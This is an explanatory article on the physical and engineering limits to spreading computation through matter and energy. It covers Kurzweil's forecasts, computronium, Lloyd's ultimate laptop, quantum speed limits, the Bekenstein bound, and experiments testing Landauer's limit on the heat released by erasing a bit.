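# Physical and engineering limits on spreading machine intelligence through matter and energy sources

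## What it would mean to fill the environment with computation

Some futurists expect computers to keep spreading until they make up much of the matter around people, or use most of the energy that flows past them. The idea appears in discussions of nanotechnology, extraterrestrial life and the future of artificial intelligence, and its best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The prediction is partly a guess about what future people or machines will want, and partly a claim about what is possible given the limits of matter, energy and heat. Physicists and engineers can quantify much of the claim, but no formula can settle the guess.

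In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2002) described two directions in which computing grows. It grows "in" when engineers use smaller pieces of matter for each step, as chipmakers do when they shrink transistors (the switches on a chip). It grows "out" when people make more chips and devote more material to them. He expected inward growth to reach a barrier somewhere below the size of molecules, which would push the expansion outward. He predicted that computing would nearly saturate the available matter and energy in and around the solar system within 200 years. That date depends heavily on his extrapolation that computing capacity would grow at least a thousandfold each decade, or at least 10⁶⁰-fold over 200 years. He named molecular computing as the coming hardware but did not explain how it would be powered or cooled.

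In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) placed the same expectation in the last of six "epochs", which begin with physics and chemistry. In the sixth, he predicted, intelligence will "saturate the matter and energy in its midst" by reorganizing both for the best attainable level of computation. Two years earlier, in What Is Enlightenment?'s *The technology of universal intelligence* (2003), he had told an interviewer that machines would convert "most of the matter and energy" in this part of the universe into processes for running intelligence. The word "most" makes this a strong claim and accounts for much of its difficulty. However, he wrote in the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near* that computing will reach vast rather than infinite levels, and that "there still appears to be a limit".

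Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps the six epochs and the date of 2045. That date has always referred to the Singularity, his word for the merging of human minds with far more capable machines, and he sets no date for saturating matter with computation. His chapter on the epochs still includes the sixth, but now covers it in a single sentence. That sentence adds the term "computronium" for matter organized at the ultimate density of computation, and omits the 2005 suggestion that signals might one day travel faster than light.

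### Three different proposals

Filling the environment with computation may mean scattering small computers through it, rebuilding its matter as computers, or capturing its energy flows to run computers. Each project needs different inventions, and each could fail while the others succeed.

The most familiar approach is to scatter many computers through the environment, which *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) called ubiquitous computing. Weiser's colleagues at PARC, the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, had built inch-sized "tabs", page-sized "pads" and blackboard-sized "boards". He looked round an ordinary room for places where writing already appears, such as book spines, thermostat labels and notes on the wall, and counted more than a hundred candidates for tabs, ten or twenty for pads and one or two for boards. He therefore aimed for hundreds of computers per room,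 all on one network. This did not require better artificial intelligence. A computer that can detect only which room it is in can already adapt its behaviour usefully, and at PARC doors opened only to the right badge.

*Next Century Challenges* (Kahn, Katz and Pister, 1999) proposed "smart dust", made up of self-contained computers a few cubic millimetres in size, called motes. Each mote would carry sensors, circuits, a battery, solar cells and an optical link. The paper suggested that later versions might be small enough to hang in the air for hours or days. Engineers have since built working motes. However many motes people scatter, the walls, soil and air around them do not become computers.

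Computronium is the extreme case of the second project, rebuilding matter. It is a hypothetical arrangement of matter that computes as well as that amount of matter can. *Computronium*, a short entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, widens this to any "physical resources" optimized for computing, which would include energy. Neither definition includes a design. The closest thing to one comes from the physicist Norman Margolus, whom Leitl (1998) quoted on a mailing list when somebody asked about the word's origin. Margolus expected the most powerful computers of the distant future to be large crystals of identical computing elements, because identical elements are easier to design, control, build and test.

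A related phrase, "programmable matter", causes a lot of confusion because its meaning has changed. Chen (2021) traces it to 1991, when Margolus and the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli used it for CAM-8, a machine that works like an array of pixels, each with its own rules for interacting with the others. *Collaborative Computation in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (2017) restates their definition as a computing medium that people can use in arbitrary amounts, adding more when they want more computing. Researchers later applied the phrase to materials that change shape, stiffness or electrical behaviour on command.

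Materials of this later kind can be very weak computers. One of Chen's examples is an electrical circuit from the University of Pennsylvania that adjusts its own resistances. After learning from 30 iris flowers, it sorted another 120 into three types with 95 percent accuracy, and it still worked, after some retraining, when the researcher Sam Dillavou cut some of its wires. This is a good result, but it involves very little computation. In the amoebot model, a mathematical model of simple particles that organize themselves into shapes, a single particle cannot store a large number. *Collaborative Computation in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* presents ways for groups of particles to count and to multiply a matrix by a vector.

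Utility fog falls somewhere between scattering and rebuilding. In *Utility Fog*, Hall (1993) imagined robots about 100 micrometres across, roughly the width of a hair, each with a ten-micrometre body and twelve telescoping arms that grip the arms of its neighbours. The resulting lattice occupies about 3 percent of the space it encloses. The mass feels soft if every robot yields to a push, and is hard and brittle if every robot resists up to some force and then lets go. Other rules make it flow like water or thin out like air. An average house would take about 10¹⁵ of these "foglets", each with a fair-sized computer inside.

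Factories would make foglets, which do not copy themselves. Those factories would depend on assemblers, machines proposed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler that would place molecules. Hall thought engineers could already build a version with robots a foot across, but that it would be prohibitively expensive. He designed the fog to imitate furniture and air, and its computing served that purpose, so a house filled with fog would fall far short of computronium.

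The third project is to run computers on all the energy from some source, such as the sunlight that falls on a desert or, with a Dyson swarm (a cloud of orbiting collectors), the Sun's whole output. This requires no tiny machines or new form of matter, and ordinary solar panels and data centres would count. Kurzweil's phrase "matter and energy" doesn't distinguish this project from rebuilding matter, but either could be done without the other. A thin layer of machines might use all the light that reaches a planet while leaving the rock underneath unchanged, and someone might turn a mountain into processors without having the energy to run them.

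### Bits, joules and waste heat

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between 0 and 1. An operation is one elementary step of computing, such as switching a logic gate, a small circuit that takes in one or two bits and outputs another. "Operation" can also mean an arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, which takes many gate switchings.

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, and a watt is one joule per second. In their smart dust proposal, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the best batteries at the time could store about 1 joule in a cubic millimetre. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a mote that must run for a day on a battery that size can draw no more than about 10 microwatts (millionths of a watt).

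One formula links power to computing:

operations per second = power ÷ energy per operation

If each operation uses 10⁻¹⁵ joules, a 20-watt machine can perform 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Increasing that rate requires either more power, which corresponds to Kurzweil's "out", or less energy per operation, which corresponds to his "in".

Temperature measures how vigorously the atoms in an object jostle at random. Scientists measure it in kelvins above absolute zero, and a room is at about 300 kelvins. The jostling can knock a very small switch in a computer into the wrong state. Temperature also affects cooling, because heat flows unaided only from warmer things to cooler ones, so a computer without a refrigerator has to run hotter than its surroundings to shed heat. Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a computer leaves as heat, so a 20-watt computer warms a room as much as a 20-watt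 heater does.

### Some yardsticks

The figure for data centres below comes from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency. It puts their electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (a terawatt-hour is a trillion watts for one hour). Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 55 gigawatts, or 55 billion watts. The other large figures are standard round numbers.

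| | Average power (watts) | Same power in human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic-millimetre mote, one day on its battery | 10⁻⁵ | one two-millionth |
| Human brain | 20 | 1 |
| The world's data centres, 2025 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 2.8 billion |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1 trillion |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.75 × 10¹⁷ | about 9 quadrillion |

The last column compares only power, since a watt in a brain and a watt in a data centre do different work. Data centres draw about 0.3 percent of the power humanity uses, and humanity uses about 1/9,000 of the power the Sun delivers to Earth.

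Steady growth closes gaps like these faster than most people expect. Data centre electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, according to the IEA. At that rate, data centres would use as much energy as humanity does now in about 38 years, and as much as all the sunlight reaching the Earth supplies in about 95. This calculation is not a forecast, and the IEA expects somewhat slower growth to 2030, but it shows why the level of a limit matters more than how far current use is below it.

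### How full is full?

In the weakest sense, filling the environment with computation means having some computing everywhere. The Earth's surface measures about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Putting a mote, or tiny computer, that uses 10 microwatts on every square metre would draw about 5 gigawatts in total, less than a tenth of what data centres already draw. The energy demand is therefore small, though making and powering that many motes would be harder than one would expect from the total.

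Using most of the environment's matter or energy for computing would be a far larger undertaking. Half of the Earth's sunlight is about 1.6 million times the present power draw of data centres. Energy also limits how much matter can operate at once, so an impressive figure for one tiny part does not show how many parts can run together. Utility fog is an example. Hall assumed electric motors that deliver a milliwatt (a thousandth of a watt) per cubic micrometre. If each of the 10¹⁵ foglets in a house had one cubic micrometre of motor and all the motors ran at full power, the house would draw 10¹² watts, a twentieth of all human energy use. Hall did not intend them to run this way, and most of the motors would be idle most of the time.

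Kurzweil was right to leave open whether the outcome would be many beings or a single one. Computers could be everywhere, or even make up most of the matter, without forming a single mind. They would also have to exchange information quickly enough to work as a whole. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, pointed out that the faster a system's parts run, the longer any signal delay seems from the inside, which is a reason to pack the parts close together. But a compact machine is hard to cool. A spread-out one sheds heat more easily but has longer delays, so a design that suits computing everywhere may suit a single mind poorly.

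### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

Sandberg wrote that physical laws constrain intelligent beings "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". The speed of light is an obvious example. Limits of present engineering, however, depend on the designs and factories people have, so they change. Weiser judged in 1991 that most planned wireless networks could never serve hundreds of machines in every room, because they had few channels and each transmitter reached 50 to 100 metres. He also saw that confining each network to a single room would solve the problem. The shortages that now slow data centres are engineering limits too. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) lists grid connections, memory chips and advanced chip packaging among them, and these have little bearing on what could exist in 2200.

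Many limits fall in between, because they follow from physics once someone chooses a material. Sandberg gives the example of computers made of molecules, which start to break up above about 10¹⁵ switchings per second because the energy involved exceeds that of their chemical bonds. The fastest transistor he cited switched in 7.8 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), or about 10¹¹ times per second. Engineers can work on narrowing the gap between those figures, but they cannot raise the upper one while still using molecules. A computer made of some denser kind of matter would escape this limit, if one is possible.

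Kurzweil answers critics who cite engineering limits with the example of the human genome. In 1990, he recalls, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing a ten-thousandth of it, and they doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The method kept improving exponentially, and the doubters were wrong. This is a fair reply to critics who treat current engineering limits as permanent, but it doesn't apply to physical laws, such as the limit set by the speed of light. A high physical limit also doesn't show that anyone can build systems that reach it, which a forecast of saturation requires.

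## How much computing a piece of matter could do

Every computer is a physical object that changes from one state to another. Its energy limits how fast it can change, and the number of states it can take limits how much information it can store. Physicists can calculate both limits for a given mass without knowing the computer's design. These limits are enormous, but a solid object could not come close to them because its chemical bonds would break first.

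### Energy limits speed

In an early attempt at a universal limit, the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination* (1962) that no machine or organism can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. He started from Einstein's equation E = mc², which gives the total energy E in a mass m, where c is the speed of light. A machine must represent its bits physically, and he assumed the best way was to use small packets of energy. On his reading of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The machine can then read at most E/h bits per second, however it divides its energy into packets. For one gram, this is about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second, which he rounded up.

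Bremermann wanted to know whether faster computers would ever solve problems by trying every possibility. He calculated that a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process at most about 10⁹³ bits. Chess has about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of moves, so this computer could not check them all, even if his constant were a thousand times larger.

Bremermann's derivation was weaker than his conclusion. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, pointed out that the uncertainty principle limits how quickly a system can turn into a distinguishably different one, not how quickly someone can measure an energy. Bekenstein and Schiffer, in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, thought later work had vindicated Bremermann "to some extent", since other arguments lead to a similar limit on communication.

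Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, replaced the conjecture with a theorem. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if a measurement can always tell them apart. The theorem applies to an isolated system whose average energy is E, counted from the lowest energy it can have. Such a system needs at least this long to reach an orthogonal state:

time = h ÷ 4E

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part behaves like a clock hand that turns at a speed proportional to its energy. At the start all the hands point the same way. The state becomes orthogonal to the original when the hands, weighted by the size of each part, cancel out exactly. In symbols, the weighted sum is S = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), where pₙ is the weight of the part with energy Eₙ, t is the time and ħ is h/2π. Margolus and Levitin then used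 the fact that cos x is never less than 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) when x is zero or more. Applying this to every hand and adding up gives

real part of S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) × imaginary part of S

When the hands cancel, both parts of S are zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t can't be smaller than h/4E.

A system can therefore flip between two states at most 4E/h times per second. It can move through a long series of different states at no more than 2E/h, or about 3 × 10³³ states per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among many switches doesn't change the total rate, because if a million switches share one joule equally, each runs at a millionth of the speed of a single switch that has the whole joule.

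Older versions of the limit used the spread of a system's energy instead of its average, and the two versions can give different values. Ness, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Observing crossover between quantum speed limits*, tested both on single atoms held in traps made of light. They put each atom into two internal states at once and shifted the trap for only one state, so that part of the atom moved while the other part stayed still as a reference. Laser pulses as short as 45 nanoseconds then recombined the parts to show how much the moving one had changed. In most of the 34 combinations of settings they tried, the energy spread set the tighter limit, but in a few the average energy set it at later times. No atom changed faster than either limit allowed.

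Sönnerborn (2025), in *Systems that saturate the Margolus–Levitin quantum speed limit*, proved that a system can run at full speed only if it uses exactly two energy levels in a particular mixture. The theorem assumes that nothing outside the system changes the forces on it. A chip driven by an external clock breaks that assumption, so a strict accounting has to include the energy of whatever drives the chip.

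A more awkward objection is that an operation need not produce an orthogonal state. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) described a quantum computer whose steps blur together in time, so that each state largely overlaps the one before. It can perform any number of logic gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states, so a given amount of energy sets no limit on its speed. However, it needs at least one extra quantum bit per step to keep track of the order, so a faster version must also be bigger. Jordan concluded that a true speed limit must also account for how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals travel. The formula 4E/h is still right for ordinary computers, which finish one state before starting the next.

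### States limit memory

A system that can take N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits. For example, ten switches have 1,024 combinations and store ten bits. Physicists already had a measure of this capacity in entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of states open to a system.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a ceiling on the entropy of anything with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R. Converted into bits, it is

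bits ≤ 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2)

or about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and metre of radius. The idea came from black holes, whose entropy grows with their surface area. In *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes*, Bekenstein described imagining an object lowered slowly towards a black hole while its fall did useful work for somebody far away. This leaves the hole with as little extra energy as possible, and so with as little extra area. If the object's own entropy were larger than the hole's gain, total entropy would fall when the object went in, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

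Physicists still argue about what the bound covers. Page, in *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018), described many counterexamples, including confined quantum fields with negative energy, which would have to hold less than no information. Bekenstein, in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, had answered several earlier challenges by insisting that the bound applies to the energy of the complete system, and Horacio Casini later proved a precise version. But Casini's version concerns how well a measurement inside a region can distinguish matter from empty space. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, called the idea that the bound generally limits how much information matter can carry "folklore rather than established fact". They found an exotic kind of quantum message that exceeds this limit unless both sender and receiver have limited space and energy.

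For anyone planning a computer, this dispute matters less than how loose the bound is. Sandberg calculated that it would let a hydrogen atom hold about four million bits. It would let a kilogram in a one-litre ball (radius 6.2 centimetres) hold 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, but directly counting the states available to that mass in that volume gives a figure tens of billions of times lower.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

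That count comes from Lloyd, who asked in 2000 what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if physics were the only constraint. He treated all of its mass as usable energy, which E = mc² puts at 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. At 4E/h, that allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. This is four times Bremermann's E/h for the same mass, although Bremermann counted bits read and Lloyd counted changes of state. Operations that pass through longer series of states would run at half the rate.

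For the memory he assumed that the energy takes the form with the most possible states, which is roughly a box of light. Light that carries 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in a litre has a temperature T of 5.9 × 10⁸ kelvins, about forty times hotter than the centre of the Sun. Its entropy, expressed in bits, is

4E ÷ (3kT ln 2) = 2.1 × 10³¹ bits

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Including other kinds of particle would raise this only slightly. Each bit could flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the machine, and in that time a bit flips several billion times, so most of the work would have to go on in separate places at once.

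Nobody could build this laptop. No known method turns ordinary matter wholly into radiation without an equal supply of antimatter. The laptop would hold 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, the energy of a 21-megaton bomb, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The light would exert a pressure of 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals on its container, nearly 200 million times the pressure that Sandberg estimated would crush diamond.

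If the container problem were solved, the laptop would still make errors, and correcting an error means expelling a random bit into the surroundings. Expelling these bits as radiation at its own temperature, the laptop could shed about 7 × 10⁴⁰ of them per second through its surface. To avoid overheating, it would have to make fewer than about one error per ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, it would have to take in 4 × 10²⁶ watts of usable power, slightly more than the Sun's total output, and release it as heat through a surface the size of a sheet of paper.

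Getting data in and out is almost as serious a problem. Lloyd considered a much smaller memory of 10²³ bits. Reading it once over a link that carries 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

Gravity may also lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts it a thousand times lower for a machine working in parallel and a billion times lower for one working in sequence. Neither correction makes the laptop easier to build. The laptop is useful as an upper limit, because a forecast that requires more than 5 × 10⁵⁰ ordinary operations per second from a kilogram is wrong.

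### What solid matter allows

The limits look very different if the computer has to stay solid. Sandberg reported an estimate by Drexler, the engineer who proposed assemblers, for memory made of a plastic-like molecule. Each bit would depend on whether a certain carbon atom has hydrogen or fluorine attached. With room for the parts that read it, Drexler arrived at about ten atoms per bit. This isn't far beyond what chemistry already does: DNA uses 32 atoms per bit, and one molecular switch that Sandberg cited uses 29. A cubic centimetre of diamond contains 1.8 × 10²³ atoms, so at ten atoms per bit it would hold about 1.8 × 10²² bits. (Sandberg's own figure is lower, at around 5 × 10²¹.)

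The theorem that sets the laptop's speed limit also sets one for solid matter. A strong chemical bond has an energy of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Putting that into 2E/h gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ changes per second, which accounts for the ceiling of about 10¹⁵ that Sandberg gave for molecular computers. Machines that work by moving parts would be slower. Drexler's design for mechanical logic, in which tiny rods slide to block one another, would take around a nanosecond per step, and its parts cannot move faster than sound travels through diamond.

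Lloyd multiplied the two limits together, using one bit per atom, and got about 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter. At Drexler's density, the result is about half that.

For comparison, the silicon in a large modern processor, measuring 800 square millimetres and 0.8 millimetres thick, weighs about 1.5 grams and might draw 1,000 watts. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the energy of one logic operation in a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules. If all the power went into switching, the chip would perform 10¹⁹ operations per second. A two-terabyte memory card of the kind used in phones stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits and weighs about a quarter of a gram. The table scales both up to a kilogram.

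| One kilogram of | Operations per second | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's ultimate laptop | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Carbon at ten atoms per bit, at the bond limit | 5 × 10³⁹ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Present processors (speed) and memory cards (bits) | 7 × 10²¹ | 6 × 10¹⁶ |

Memory has much less room to grow than speed. Solid matter could hold about 80 million times more data than today's memory cards, while the gap in speed is nearly a billion billion times. The gaps exist partly because chipmakers use many electrons and atoms for each bit, which makes chips reliable and possible to manufacture. Lloyd expected the limits on memory to be easier to approach than those on speed, partly because storing one bit per atom needs no extreme temperatures. Quantum computers already store information on single atoms, but only on very few at a time.

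Heat makes the speed in the middle row much less believable. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the Landauer limit. If each operation released only that much heat, one kilogram running at 5 × 10³⁹ operations per second would give off about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 80 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could run at that speed only if almost none of its operations erased anything. Bonds limit how fast a single switch can run, but a kilogram of such switches would melt at a tiny fraction of that speed.

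### Does a rock already compute?

Kurzweil said in *The Singularity Is Near* that ordinary matter is already computing, since its atoms change state so quickly. He estimated that a one-kilogram rock holds at least 10²⁷ bits in the states of its particles, and that their interactions amount to about 10⁴² calculations per second. He accepted that this activity is close to random and does nothing useful, but he took the figure as a sign of what the same matter could do if somebody organized it.

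How much computing a piece of matter could do depends on what one counts. Lloyd's assumption of one bit per atom gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a kilogram. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* considers treating a system's energy as the rate at which it computes. By that standard, any kilogram of matter, even a rock, already performs as many operations as the ultimate laptop. Reilly and Lloyd count every chemical bond that forms or breaks in a human body as an operation, and get 10²⁰ to 10²² per second, about as many as they estimate for all the world's electronic computers. *Morphological computational capacity of Physarum polycephalum* (2025) applies the Margolus–Levitin formula to a slime mould. These are reasonable ways to measure physical activity, but they include activity that nobody can use to run a calculation of their choice.

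The philosopher Hilary Putnam went further in *Representation and Reality* (1988), arguing that every ordinary object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. One such program might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's exact physical conditions at four successive moments, numbered 1 to 4, will all differ because its surroundings keep disturbing it. If "A" is defined as "condition 1 or 3" and "B" as "condition 2 or 4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), saying that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in its molecules matched the program's structure. Both were attacking the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program, since that view implies that walls are conscious if every wall runs every program.

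David Chalmers answered in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real computer must also do the right thing in cases that never come up. A calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would have shown 5 for 2 + 3, but Putnam's labels don't specify what the rock would have done in other cases. Chalmers admitted that this requirement alone is too weak, because a rock with a dependable clock inside and a dial that stays where someone sets it could still count as running any program that takes no input. He therefore also required that each of the many values that make up a program's state, such as the contents of a memory cell, correspond to its own part of the object, and that these parts affect one another as the program requires.

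This reply is convincing for engineering purposes, though philosophers can still argue over what should count as a part. A program with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and a rock would have to behave correctly from each one. Putnam's method also saves no work, because somebody must already know what the program does, by running it on something else, to decide which conditions of the rock to label "A".

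Experiments give a better idea of how much useful computing people can get from matter that was not designed for it. In physical reservoir computing, researchers leave a material as it is, feed signals into it and train only a simple final step that interprets its response. In a physical neural network, they also adjust the inputs or the material until they get the response they want. Momeni and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation-free training of deep physical neural networks*, trained systems based on several kinds of wave to recognize vowels and images, without needing a detailed model of the physics. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, used a light-based device, a simple electronic circuit and a metal plate shaken by a loudspeaker. The plate helped to sort handwritten digits with about 87 percent accuracy, compared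 with about 92 percent for one of the simplest standard programs.

The oldest of these experiments used the least modified material. Fernando and Sojakka (2003), in *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket*, made waves in a tank of water with motors, filmed the surface and gave the pictures to a simple program. The program learned to tell the spoken words "zero" and "one" apart and to detect whether exactly one of two inputs was on, which an ordinary chip can do with a handful of transistors. The waves combined the inputs in a way the program couldn't manage alone, but the camera and computer performed far more operations than the task required.

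Control and readout are the bottleneck in all of these systems. A metal plate weighing a few grams has roughly 5 × 10²² atoms, each vibrating about 10¹³ times per second, for a total of about 5 × 10³⁵ vibrations per second. A sound recording of the plate carries about a million bits per second. The loudspeaker pushes on all the atoms together and the microphone picks up their combined motion, so almost none of the activity in the metal can be controlled or measured. To use more of it, an engineer would have to build in a way to set and read small groups of atoms separately, which would make the plate a computer chip.

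## The energy and heat that each step of computing costs

Real chips turn energy into heat whenever they set or read a bit. The laws of physics require a computer to release heat only when it discards information, and then very little. Today's chips release tens of thousands of times that minimum or more each time they switch a logic gate, and over a billion times as much when they fetch one bit from memory. Most of this excess comes from how chips are engineered, but some of it would remain in any chip of the present kind.

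### Why erasing a bit releases heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A simple one-bit memory is a particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier, with the left well standing for 0 and the right for 1. Before erasure the particle is equally likely to be in either well, so the memory has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing the bit puts the particle in the left well wherever it started, which leaves only one possible state and reduces the entropy to zero.

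Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The argument does not depend on what the particle or the wells are made of, so it applies to any memory of this kind. A 20-watt computer whose only heat came from erasing bits at this limit could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

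Logic gates discard information too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. If all four pairs are equally likely, two bits of information go in and only 0.81 come out. The gate must therefore release at least 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat on average, unless something else keeps a record of the inputs.

Erasing a bit takes less energy if the erasure is allowed to fail sometimes. If the particle ends up in the correct well with probability p, the minimum energy falls to kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. An error rate of 5 percent lowers it by almost a third, so anyone testing the limit must erase very reliably or correct for the failures.

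### Measuring the limit

A group in Lyon that included Antoine Bérut and Sergio Ciliberto first tested the limit directly in 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) gave the full account in *Information and thermodynamics*. They held a glass bead two micrometres wide in water, using a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times per second. This created two wells with a barrier between them, and the well the bead occupied stored one bit. At full laser power, the bead would have crossed the barrier by chance only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water sideways so that its drag pushed the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They calculated the heat from the bead's path and the force on it.

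When the experimenters repeated the erasure a few hundred times at each setting, slower erasures released less heat. Their results extrapolate to 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, close to the theoretical limit of 0.693 kT, while an erasure lasting ten seconds released about 1.5 kT. In some runs, random kicks from the water provided most of the push on the bead, and the heat released was below the limit or even negative. This doesn't violate the limit, which applies only to the average. A weakness of the experiment is that the average excludes runs in which the bead ended in the wrong well.

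Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem. They tracked a smaller particle with a camera and pushed it around with electric fields, updated every hundredth of a second, so that it moved as if it were in two wells. They could give these wells any shape, so they could make the barrier between them high enough to prevent escapes. Complete erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT in the slow limit. They also raised and lowered the barrier in the same way without tilting the wells, so the particle could end up on either side and no information was lost. This took only 0.05 ± 0.03 kT.

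That control is the most convincing part of the evidence because it links the energy dissipated to losing information rather than to moving the particle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a similar result for electric charge. When experimenters moved charge through a resistor without erasing information, they dissipated much less than kT ln 2.

Other groups have since tested magnets, circuits and single atoms. In *Work as a function of protocol duration*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springy beam that vibrates about 1,090 times per second. The beam comes within 1 percent of the limit in about a fifth of a second, far quicker than the bead. An erasure lasting ten vibrations, or 9 milliseconds, takes about 1.1 kT of work. Below about 2 milliseconds, the beam can't shed heat fast enough and warms up, which increases the work further. The group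 cut the work of one such fast erasure by three quarters by letting a machine-learning program choose how to move the wells.

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment with two unequal wells, in which erasing a bit took less than the Landauer limit of kT ln 2. A particle has more possible positions in a wider well, and this extra entropy can offset some of the entropy that erasure removes. The second law still holds for the whole system.

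These memories were all built for the laboratory. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested a silicon cell of the type used in computer memory, which stores a bit as charge behind a transistor that acts as a gate. By counting single electrons, they found that erasing the cell released more heat than the Landauer limit, however slowly they did it. Charge in such a cell has only one natural resting level. The closed gate holds the charge away from that level, and when the gate opens, the charge rushes back and releases its energy as heat. By their formula, erasing with about two errors per thousand tries releases about six times the limit, and reducing the errors releases more. Since most circuits consist of transistors and stored charge, the researchers expect the same problem throughout modern electronics.

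### Where a chip's energy goes

A factor of six is small compared with what real chips waste. Some of the wasted energy makes them reliable. The chance that random thermal motion carries a bit over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. A chip with 10¹¹ transistors, each switching 10⁹ times per second, has about 3 × 10²⁷ chances per year for such an error. Keeping the expected number of errors to one per year requires a barrier about 63 kT high, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is some 90 times the Landauer limit. An ordinary chip dissipates this energy as heat each time a transistor switches.

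Sending a signal along a wire takes much more energy. The wire must be charged to raise its voltage, which stores ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, or the charge the wire holds per volt. Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹² farads per centimetre. At 0.7 volts, signalling along one centimetre takes about 5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 170 million times the Landauer limit. Making the wire thinner hardly reduces this energy, because the capacitance per centimetre stays about the same. It also raises the wire's resistance, which slows the signal.

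Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, collected figures for the typical energy use of CMOS, the silicon technology in nearly all processors. The last column here compares these figures with the Landauer limit at room temperature.

| Step | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage through one transistor in 10⁻¹⁰ seconds | 10⁻¹⁸ | 350 |
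| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 35,000 to 35 million |
| Storing a bit in main memory | 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.5 million |
| One 16-bit arithmetic step | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 52 million |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 210 million |
| Fetching a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.7 billion |
| Sending a bit to another chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Fetching one bit from main memory takes more energy than thirty 16-bit arithmetic steps. Chip designers therefore try to use each piece of data many times per fetch.

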